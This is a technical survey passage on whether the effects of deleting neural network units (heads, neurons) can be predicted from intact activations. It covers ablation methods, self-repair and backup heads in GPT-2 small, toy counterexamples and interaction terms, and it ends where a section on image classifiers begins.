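# Predicting the effects of deleting neural network units from intact activations, and the problem of self-repair

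## What it means to predict the effect of deleting a unit

Ablation is a standard way to find out what a unit inside a trained neural network does. A researcher deletes the unit, runs the network again and measures how the output changed. A unit can be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers treat a behavioural deficit after damage to a brain region as evidence that the region takes part in the behaviour. The paper also notes that an ablation can show that a network uses something, but not how the network uses it.

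Researchers can also run the intact network and record what each unit does, which takes less compute than ablation. The question is how well they can predict the effect of deleting a unit from this recording, alone or with some additional information.

Predicting the effects of deletions is useful partly because there are too many possible deletions to test. Testing attention heads singly takes one evaluation per head, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, and found that most heads contributed little. Testing finer units and combinations takes far more evaluations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 156 units if one counts only heads and MLP layers, and 32,491 connections between its parts, according to Li and Janson (2024)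 in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Those 156 units form 12,090 pairs and about 10^47 subsets. The MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, which form some 680 million pairs. Combinations matter whenever one unit can stand in for another.

The other motive is to learn whether a unit's activity is good evidence of its role. Interpretability researchers often infer the role from a correlation, for example concluding that a neuron is "for" French because it is active on French text. If activity reliably predicted the effect of deletion, such inferences would deserve some trust even where nobody has checked them; otherwise, each one needs checking.

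### The parts of a transformer, on one prompt

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct continuation is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

The network first splits the prompt into tokens, roughly one per word here, and turns each into a vector. Every number or vector it computes between this step and the answer is an activation. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, whereas weights stay fixed after training.

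Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's vector. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final stream is the token's vector plus everything the units added.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the final word "to", a head attends to earlier positions, meaning that it assigns them weights, and writes a transformed copy of their contents into the stream at "to". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang and colleagues found three late heads, which they call name movers, that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the stream, making "Mary" a more likely output. They also found two heads that make "Mary" less likely by writing in the opposite direction.

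An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the stream at that position, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, scales a fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream.

After the last layer, the network rescales the stream to a standard size (using LayerNorm or a similar operation) and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers usually summarize performance on the IOI task with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

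### What to write in a unit's place

To delete a name mover, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, because a transformer has no blank value. Four replacements are common, and the choice among them changes what the experiment measures.

Zero ablation replaces a unit's output with zeros. This is simple, and it removes everything the unit contributed, including whatever it contributes identically on every prompt. Later units may rely on that constant part as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues guess that this is why their zero ablations gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a unit.

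Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over some set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head wrote the same vector on every prompt, mean-ablating it would therefore have no effect, but zero-ablating it could have a large one. The set of inputs also matters. Averaging a name mover's output over many prompts keeps the information that a name belongs at that position but removes which name it is. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would also preserve the information that a name is repeated, which helps solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

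Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. That value is one the unit really produces, but it carries information from the wrong input. If the value comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob, for example, the name mover may now promote "Alice".

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion (the network loses the information the unit carried about the prompt) and spoofing (the replacement value gives later units false information, or conflicts with what they receive from elsewhere). In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs depends entirely on one unit. Pure deletion should make it assign equal probability to both labels, which gives a modest loss. Replacing the unit's value with its value on the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, which gives an infinite loss.

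Optimal ablation is their remedy. It replaces the unit's activation with the constant that does the least harm on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is the output with the unit fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their expected losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. This result applies to zero, mean and resample ablation.

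For the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since all of the replacements contain no information about the prompt. Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every unit. Li and Janson also concede that the best constant may bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task, which complicates the study of backups.

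All four can push the network outside its usual activations. Zero or an average may be a value that the unit never takes. Li and Janson also observe that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one of them, so changing a single value nearly always creates a combination that training never produced. The final rescaling adds another distortion. The network divides the stream by a scaling factor, so shrinking that factor amplifies everything else in the stream. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and examined the tokens where that head mattered most. The factor shrank on 90.66% of them under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

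The choice of replacement value can change the conclusions. Li and Janson ranked units by the damage each method did and compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt where only the names differ. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal. In a more drastic test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a preprint, kept a small set of units and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also wiped out the units that had been opposing the answer, which is unrelated to the units kept.

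Coarse findings can be more robust than exact rankings. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several kinds of ablation. Under mean ablation, deleting the neurons most important to one domain still lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in that domain, compared with 0.6 points on tasks from other domains. A tenfold difference like that can persist despite noise in the method that would change the exact order of 156 units. A claim to predict "the effect of ablation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of ablation.

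### Direct effect, total effect and repair

Suppose a name mover adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary". Deleting it will not necessarily lower that logit by 0.5, because later units also read the residual stream and their outputs may change.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, formalise the difference with the tools of causal inference. Write $Y$ for the output of interest, $Z$ for the unit, $z$ for its intact activation and $z'$ for the replacement. The total effect lets everything downstream respond:

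$$TE = Y(Z = z') - Y(Z = z)$$

The direct effect is the effect of the same replacement when all the other units are held at their values from the intact run. Ablation measures the total effect, but the direct effect can be computed without it. As long as the final rescaling stays fixed, the logits are the sum of the units' contributions, so the direct effect of zeroing a unit is the negative of its contribution.

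A unit's direct effect can be smaller or larger than the total effect of deleting it. Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name "John". They affect the output mainly through the name movers, so a ranking by direct effect would miss most of what they do. The direct effect can also overstate the total effect, because later units may make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and Wang et al., McGrath et al., and Rushing and Nanda all observed it in language models. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the unit's direct effect. If deleting a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When the unit had a positive direct effect and this value is negative, they call it breakage, meaning that later units got worse without their usual input.

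Redundancy differs from self-repair, though either can leave the model's answer unchanged after a deletion. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes. Deleting one lowers the difference from 4 to 2, and the model still answers "Mary". The heads are redundant for getting the answer right, but no other unit's contribution changed, so there was no self-repair. If a later head that used to add nothing starts to add 1.5 once the first head is deleted, that is self-repair, and the later head is called a backup.

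McGrath and colleagues use a toy model, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ is a later unit. If $f$ gives 0 while $x$ is intact and $u$ once $x is deleted, the output stays at $u$ and $f$ is a pure backup. If instead $f = -x$, the output is 0 both before and after the deletion. Here $f$ is a counterweight, which cancels $x$ while $x$ is present and gives 0 once it is gone. The total effect of deleting $x$ is zero in both cases, but in a recording of the intact model the counterweight is active, while the backup gives 0 on every input, like a unit that does nothing.

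### Four levels of information

Whether a prediction is impressive depends on what went into it. The possible inputs form a ladder, from the least information to the most:

1. Activations alone. The predictor has a recording of the intact model on some set of inputs and may use anything computable from it: how large a unit's activation is, how much it varies, how it correlates with other units or with the right answer.
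2. Activations with weights or gradients. The predictor may also use the network's parameters, or the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each activation. It still runs only the intact model.
3. A sample of ablations. Researchers ablate some units or combinations, fit a model to the results, and predict the rest.
4. The ablation itself. Researchers run the ablated model and compare it with the original. For the effect of that particular ablation this is measurement, not prediction, but the comparison may explain the effect or help to predict others.

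Levels 1 and 2 both take little compute because one run of the intact model per input, plus one backward pass for gradients, covers every unit. At level 4, the compute grows with the number of units or combinations of units.

Some familiar quantities sit higher on the ladder than they look. The direct effect sounds like an observation, but computing it takes the unembedding weights, so it belongs on level 2. So does the first-order estimate, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the output:

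$$\Delta Y \approx (z' - z)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}$$

Li and Janson object that a gradient is local. It describes the effect of a small change, but an ablation often makes a large change to the input of a highly nonlinear function. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the replacement value to the intact one. Geiger and colleagues show that the results, summed over all the neurons in a representation, exactly equal the change in output from replacing that representation. But every point on the line except the intact end requires running the network with altered activations. The exactness therefore depends on intervening on the network, so the method no longer belongs to level 2.

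The boundary between levels 1 and 2 matters most for judging correlational evidence. Intact activations may not be enough to predict a deletion's effect, even in principle, because two networks can produce the same recorded activations and respond differently to the same deletion. Weights and gradients carry information about how a network would respond under conditions that were not recorded.

### How to score a prediction

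Four measures recur in the literature.

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of units by predicted and by measured effect | 1 is the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the reverse; sizes don't count |
| R² on held-out cases | Predicted and measured sizes, on cases that played no part in the fitting | 1 is exact, 0 is no better than guessing the average, below 0 is worse than that |
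| Sign agreement | Whether ablation raises or lowers the output | The share of correct calls; compare it with always guessing the commoner sign |
| ROC-AUC | How well a score separates two classes, such as backups and other heads | The chance that a random member of the class outranks a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |

A method can score well on one metric and poorly on another. If most units have effects near zero, a few units with large effects can dominate R² while barely changing the rank correlation. "Held-out" also needs to be defined, because new prompts for familiar units are usually an easier test than new units, and new combinations of units may be harder still.

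Sign agreement makes sense only for an output measure that a deletion can either raise or lower. The logit difference is such a measure, because deleting one of the heads that oppose "Mary" may raise it. Li and Janson instead measure the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. This distance cannot fall below zero, so even a deletion that improves the answer counts as damage.

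*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), another recent preprint, ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone and checked how well the ranking identified the known backups for the IOI task. The ROC-AUC was 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. At 0.753, a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen non-backup about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. Because few of the 144 heads are backups, the top of the list could still consist mostly of other heads. The ranking also used real ablations of every head, which provide more information than any recording of the intact model contains.

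## What activations can and cannot determine in theory

Correlation and the effect of deletion already come apart in a network with two units and no nonlinearity. Let the output be

$$y = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

where both units have mean 0 and variance 1 over the recorded inputs and their correlation is 0.9. With means of 0, zero ablation and mean ablation coincide. Deleting $h_1$ changes the output by $-w_1h_1$, so the average squared error it causes is $w_1^2$. The correlation between $h_1$ and $y$ depends on both weights, because the covariance of the two is $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2$.

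If $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output $y$ is just $h_2$, so ablating $h_1$ has no effect even though $h_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the output. Correlation can also understate the effect of ablation. If $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1/0.9 \approx -1.11$, $h_1$ has no correlation with the output, yet ablating it causes a squared error of 1, over four times the variance of $y$.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Correlation of $h_1$ with $y$ | Squared error from ablating $h_1$ | Squared error if $w_2$ may then be refitted |
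|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.19 |

Although this statistic fails, activations can still be enough to predict the effect of deletion. Someone who has recorded $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$, and knows that the readout is linear, can regress $y$ on both units and recover both weights exactly. The regression works because the units sometimes differ. If their correlation were 1, they would be equal on every input, and all pairs of weights with the same sum would produce the same recording. For example, the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all give $y = h_1$, but deleting $h_1$ increases the loss by 1, 0 and 25 respectively.

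### Refitting the surviving weights

The last column of the table gives the error that remains if someone deletes $h_1$ and then adjusts $w_2$ to compensate. The best linear prediction of $h_1$ from $h_2$ is $0.9\,h_2$, so when $w_1 = 1$ the best adjustment raises $w_2$ by 0.9. The remaining error is $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$, which has variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

The general rule comes from a pruning method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, designed for removing single weights from a trained network. They start at a minimum of the training error, where the gradient is zero. A small change $\delta w$ in the weights then raises the error by about $\tfrac12\,\delta w^\top H\,\delta w$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Deleting weight $q$ fixes one entry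 of the change, $\delta w_q = -w_q$, and leaves the others free. Minimising the error under that constraint gives

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The first formula says how far to move each surviving weight, and the second gives the error left after the move.

To turn this into a statement about activations, take the error to be half the mean squared error, as Hassibi and Stork do. They show that for a well-fitted network $H$ is approximately the covariance matrix of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. In a linear readout, the gradient with respect to a unit's weight is simply the unit's activation. $H$ is therefore the covariance matrix of the units, again assuming means of 0, and the quadratic formula is exact. By a standard identity, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$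 is the variance of unit $q$ that remains after the best linear prediction from all the other units. Doubling $L_q$ to undo the factor of one half gives

$$\text{squared error after refitting} = w_q^2 \; \mathrm{Var}(h_q \mid \text{the other units})$$

In the two-unit example the conditional variance is 0.19, as before.

Ablation leaves the remaining weights as training set them, so the loss in the second row of the table is 1. If the correlation between the units rose to 0.99, the error after refitting would fall to about 0.02, but the loss from ablation without refitting would still be 1. We can therefore use how well a unit's neighbours predict its activation as evidence about the error after pruning and refitting, but not as evidence that ablating the unit is harmless.

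The same quadratic formula gives the increase in error without refitting when every other entry of $\delta w$ is set to zero. The increase is $w_q^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_q)$, with the plain variance in place of the conditional one. An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990), uses this criterion, which is correct for ablation in a linear readout. Hassibi and Stork criticise the method for treating $H$ as diagonal, and for pruning their criticism is fair. In a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, Optimal Brain Damage and a rule that removes the smallest weight chose different weights, and retraining could not repair the removal of either. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a third weight and adjusted the rest to reach zero error. Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they examined, which suggests that the increases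 in error with and without refitting usually differ.

### A backup that leaves no trace in the recording

A nonlinear network can make up for a deletion without any refitting if training has already put the compensation into its weights. Let the input $x$ be uniform on $(0, 1]$, and let

$$p = x, \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2p), \quad n = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad y = p + b + n$$

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the intact model $p$ equals $x$, so $b$ and $n$ both apply ReLU to $-x$ and return 0. The output is $x$, and $p$ supplies all of it.

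| Ablation | $p$ | $b$ | $n$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| $p$ set to 0 | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| $b$ set to 0 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| $n$ set to 0 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| $p$ and $n$ set to 0 | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| $p$ and $b$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ set to its mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

By any measure taken from a recording, $p$ has maximal importance. It correlates perfectly with the output, and the direct effect of zeroing it is $-x$, the whole output. But the total effect is zero, because $b$ switches on and exactly replaces $p$'s contribution. Ablating both $p$ and $b$ removes the output.

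In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ are indistinguishable. Both are 0 on every input, and their inputs to the ReLU are also identical. The output has the same gradient with respect to each, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $p$ doesn't reveal the backup either, because a small change in $p$ leaves $b$ at 0. Recording more inputs wouldn't help, even inputs outside the original range, because $x - 2p$ and $-x$ are equal as long as $p$ equals $x$.

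The weights do distinguish the two. The unit $b$ has a weight of 1 on $x$ and −2 on $p$, so it will switch on whenever $p$ falls below half of $x$. The unit $n$ has a weight of −1 on $x$ and none on $p$, so it will never respond to $p$.

A second network, identical except that another copy of $n$ replaces $b$, has the same activations as the first on every input. Zero-ablating $p$ leaves the output at $x$ in one network but changes it to 0 in the other. Any predictor that takes only the recorded activations as input must give the same answer for both networks, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

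Whether $b$ acts as a backup also depends on the replacement value. Mean ablation fixes $p$ at 0.5, so $b$ applies ReLU to $x - 1$, which is never positive. There is then no repair, and the output is 0.5 for every input. A researcher using zero ablation would call $p$ dispensable, but with mean ablation would conclude that all the information about $x$ passes through $p$. Resample ablation falls in between. If the replacement comes from another input $x'$, $b$ switches on only when $x'$ is below half of $x$, which happens for one pair in four, and it repairs only part of the damage. Under optimal ablation the best constant is 0, so the loss is 0, which is the risk with backups that Li and Janson concede.

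### What the general theorems say

*Conditional Co-Ablation* formalizes the blind spot as a theorem. It defines an intact-state score as any score for a unit that depends only on the unit's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the unit alone. Such a score can use the result of a real ablation, but it cannot use the weights or consider units jointly.

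Proposition 1 states that, for some model and input distribution, there are a set $S$ of primary units and two other units, $b$ and $n$, that have identical intact-state information but different effects once $S$ is removed. Ablating $b$ or $n$ alone has no effect. After $S$ is removed, ablating $b$ changes the output, but ablating $n$ still does not. Any score computed only from intact-state information must therefore be the same for both units, although only $b$ is a backup.

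The proof uses a model with a single input. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and let both candidates have activation 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is a fixed direction in the space of logits. The unit $n$ does not appear. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$, so both the derivative with respect to $b$ and the effect of ablating it are zero. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, and $b$ alone supplies the missing $w$. Unlike the ReLU backup, this one is active all the time, and only its influence on the output is dormant. Searching a recording for units that stay silent would not find it.

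Causal inference has a broader result of the same kind. It builds on Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about what variables do when nobody interferes, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) reports that for almost any causal model there is a neural model that reproduces all of its observational data but behaves differently under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite, deterministic version of the problem, which is closer to a neural network, where the input fixes every activation exactly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the hierarchy to diagnose mismatches between claims and evidence in interpretability, because saying that a head "mediates" a behaviour is a claim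 about causal influence inside the model.

These results apply only to an investigator who has nothing but the observations. Someone studying a neural network usually also has the weights, which are the causal model. Even partial knowledge of the model helps. *The Causal-Neural Connection* notes that a causal diagram, which records which variables feed into which, constrains the possible effects of interventions. In the ReLU example, the diagram would be enough to exclude $n$, which takes no input from $p$. It would exclude much less in a transformer, where almost every later unit takes input from the same residual stream.

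### Interactions among two and three units

If the effects of separate ablations simply added up, a researcher could test each unit once and predict every combination. The interaction terms measure the departure from that. Write $d_M$ for the output of the intact model minus its output when all the units in the set $M$ are ablated. For two units, the interaction is whatever the joint effect contains beyond the separate effects:

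$$I_{ab} = d_{ab} - d_a - d_b$$

With three units there are three such pairs, plus a remainder that no pair accounts for:

$$I_{abc} = d_{abc} - d_{ab} - d_{ac} - d_{bc} + d_a + d_b + d_c$$

Rearranged, the joint effect of ablating all three is the sum of seven terms:

$$d_{abc} = d_a + d_b + d_c + I_{ab} + I_{ac} + I_{bc} + I_{abc}$$

This is a Möbius expansion, and it continues in the same way for larger sets. It holds for any network because it is true by definition, but its terms differ a great deal between networks, as three simple designs show.

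| How three units produce the output | Effect of ablating one | Effect of ablating two | Effect of ablating three | Each pair interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output is 1 if any unit is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output is 1 only if all are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the second design, a researcher could test every unit and every pair without finding any effect. A pair interaction is positive when each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. In the ReLU example, deleting $p$ or $b$ alone has an effect of 0, but deleting both has an effect of $x$, so the interaction is $x$. The interaction is negative when each unit is useless without the other, because once one is deleted, deleting the other does no further harm.

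A set of $k$ units has $2^k - 1$ terms, one for every combination of units that could be deleted.

Proposition 2 of *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way around the counting when the question concerns one candidate $u$ and one known set $S$. The effect of ablating $u$ after $S$ has gone is $d_{S \cup \{u\}} - d_S$. Expand both terms. Every interaction that doesn't involve $u$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

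$$d_{u \mid S} - d_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The change in a unit's effect is thus the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed set. If $S$ is the three name movers of the IOI task, the right-hand side has seven terms. Computing their sum takes four runs of the model: intact, without $u$, without $S$, and without both. Computing each term separately would take sixteen runs.

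Positive and negative interaction terms can cancel, so an unchanged effect doesn't prove that there are no interactions. The researcher must also specify $S$ in advance, and each run is a real ablation, which puts the method on the fourth level of the ladder. Proposition 2 identifies the right quantity to measure but provides no predictions from the intact model. The terms it sums can be large in practice. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers of GPT-2 small together with their eight known backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

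### Interaction inside a single patch

Interactions also affect measurements of a single unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examines activation patching, in which a researcher copies a unit's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The clean prompt is the one of interest, and the corrupted prompt lacks the relevant information. Noising, a form of resample ablation, copies the corrupted activation into the clean run, while denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run.

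Let $h$ be the unit's output on the clean prompt and $r$ everything that reaches later layers by another route, such as the residual stream and the other heads in the layer. Let $h'$ and $r'$ be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt. Then

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h'), \qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y(r',h) - Y(r',h')$$

Both expressions replace $h$ with $h'$, but against different backgrounds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between them, noising minus denoising, the mediated interaction (INT). It is the pair interaction from the last section with the sign reversed, where the second "unit" is everything that bypasses the first. A negative INT therefore suggests compensation.

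In the ReLU network, let the clean input be $x = 1$ and the corrupted input be $x = 0.1$. Noising $p$ sets it to 0.1, which raises $b$ to 0.8, so the output falls only from 1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.1. Denoising $p$ raises the output on the corrupted input from 0.1 to 1, an effect of 0.9. The mediated interaction is therefore −0.8. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same pattern in GPT-2 small for head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. Its denoising effect on the logit difference was 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, but its noising effect was only 0.294 because of an interaction of −2.281. The head ranked twelfth by noising effect, and noising is close to what most ablation studies do.

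Ranking by the denoising effect instead causes a different error. Some heads in GPT-2 small detect that a name has occurred twice. When the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, these heads have nothing to detect and no downstream component would use their output, so their denoising effects are close to zero. Ranking by the noising effect placed all nine of these heads in the top 26, while ranking by the denoising effect placed only one there.

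Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove when the interaction vanishes. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = (h - h')^\top\, \bar H\, (r - r')$$

where $\bar H$ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. (This is a different matrix from the Hessian of Optimal Brain Surgeon, which concerned the error and the weights.) The interaction is zero if the unit has the same output on both prompts, if everything else is the same on both prompts, or if the two changes have effects on the output that simply add. The last condition covers any network that is linear between the two states. Interactions should also be small when the prompts are close, since both differences in the formula are then small.

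Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings on several tasks. When the two prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. On the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. A researcher can therefore find almost no interaction or a great deal of it among the same heads, depending on the prompts.

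Networks built by hand can have weaker interactions between units than trained networks do. Tracr compiles written algorithms into transformers whose mechanism is known in advance, which researchers use to test interpretability methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was below 0.00001 in 99 of 129 Tracr models. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so different units rarely feed into the same nonlinear step. A prediction method can therefore do well on these models without handling most of what makes prediction hard in trained ones.

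Patching and ablation can disagree even when units do not interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that in a purely additive model, patching measures the difference between a unit's values on two inputs, while ablation measures its value on one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other. Suppose two units each have the value 3 on input A and 1 on input B, and the network answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 2.5, so it answers "yes" on A and "no" on B. Copying either unit's value from A into the run on B raises the sum to 4 and flips the answer. Zeroing either unit leaves a sum of 3 on A and 1 on B, so neither answer changes. The patching results suggest that each unit is decisive, while the ablation results suggest that each is dispensable. This looks like self-repair, even though neither unit's value changes when the other is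 zeroed.

Khemais also tested how well the additive model predicts the effects of ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the additive prediction tended to be less accurate when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A clean threshold between predictable and unpredictable cases appeared in the first 14 ablations but did not hold in the other 25.

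### Interactions between groups of units

The expansion applies to groups as well as to single units, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it on the 26 heads that Wang et al. had identified as the circuit for the IOI task. Ablating those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because ablating the other 118 heads raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was gone. When the circuit was intact, ablating those 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. They help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so even the sign of their effect depends on which other heads are missing.

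Some pairs of heads interacted positively and others negatively. The heads that reduce attention to the repeated name depend on the heads that detect the repetition, and all 36 pairs between the two groups had negative interactions, as in the third row of the table of designs. Name movers and their backups should interact positively, and some did. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. But under this kind of ablation, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had interactions with them of 0.02 or less in size, so their effects were nearly the same whether or not the name movers were present. Knowing that a unit is labeled a backup therefore isn't enough to predict how its effect will change.

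Other papers also find strong interactions, though they use different terms. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) divides the interaction between GPT-2 heads on the IOI task into redundancy and synergy. It finds the strongest synergy between induction heads (one of the groups that help detect the repeated name) and the heads that reduce attention to that name, which fits the negative interactions above. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated eight triplets of features in a model trained on data from biological cells. For triplets from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 of the sum of the separate effects. Of 5,000 measurements, 94.1% fell short of the sum and only 7 exceeded it. The paper calls this redundancy, but backups would produce the opposite result, because deleting a unit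 together with its backup does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Eight triplets are a small sample, and the features were chosen from known pathways.

### Where a recording does contain the answer

Activations recorded without any intervention are sometimes enough to determine the effect of deleting a unit, even if the unit's value varies. A network's output depends only on its complete state at a given layer, meaning all the values available to later layers. If two recorded inputs produce states at that layer that are identical except for one unit, the output on the second input is exactly what resample ablation would produce on the first when it replaces that unit's value with its value on the second.

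This explains why the linear example was solvable and the ReLU example was not. With a correlation of 0.9, the two linear units varied separately often enough for a regression to recover their weights. In the ReLU network, $p$ never differed from $x$, so the recording contained no state resembling the one after the ablation. Recordings from large language models are unlikely to contain an exact match for the ablated state because, as Li and Janson observed, changing one activation nearly always creates a combination that training never produced. A predictor therefore has to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about the function beyond the recorded states. The usual assumption is linearity, and the formula for INT shows what this leaves out.

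A small change to the ReLU network shows why a trained model might be easier to read than the theorems suggest. If $p$ is a noisy copy of $x$ instead of an exact one, $b$ switches on whenever the noise takes $p$ below half of $x$, so the recorded activations show $b$ turning on exactly when $p$ fails. Proposition 1 requires a perfectly dormant backup, and natural variation of this kind would break the dormancy. There is a hint that intact activations also carry some information about backups in GPT-2 small, where the best intact-state score tried in *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified the known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.665, only slightly better than chance.

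The theorems don't establish how common such cases are. Proposition 1 is proved with a single network built by hand. The causal result covers "almost any" model, but that phrase refers to an abstract space of causal models, not to the networks that gradient descent produces. The result also guarantees only that some other model would respond differently to an intervention, not that the difference would be large. A trained network might contain many units like $b$ or none, and its backups might be silent or leave clear traces in ordinary activity. Answering either question for a given network requires deleting units.

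## Deletion experiments in networks small enough to test every unit

In a small network, researchers can delete every unit in turn and compare the resulting damage with the damage predicted from the unit's activations. Early studies, from 2018 and 2019, used image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and their results seemed to conflict on whether activations predict importance at all. Much of the conflict came from differences in how the studies scored the damage.

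### Class selectivity in image classifiers

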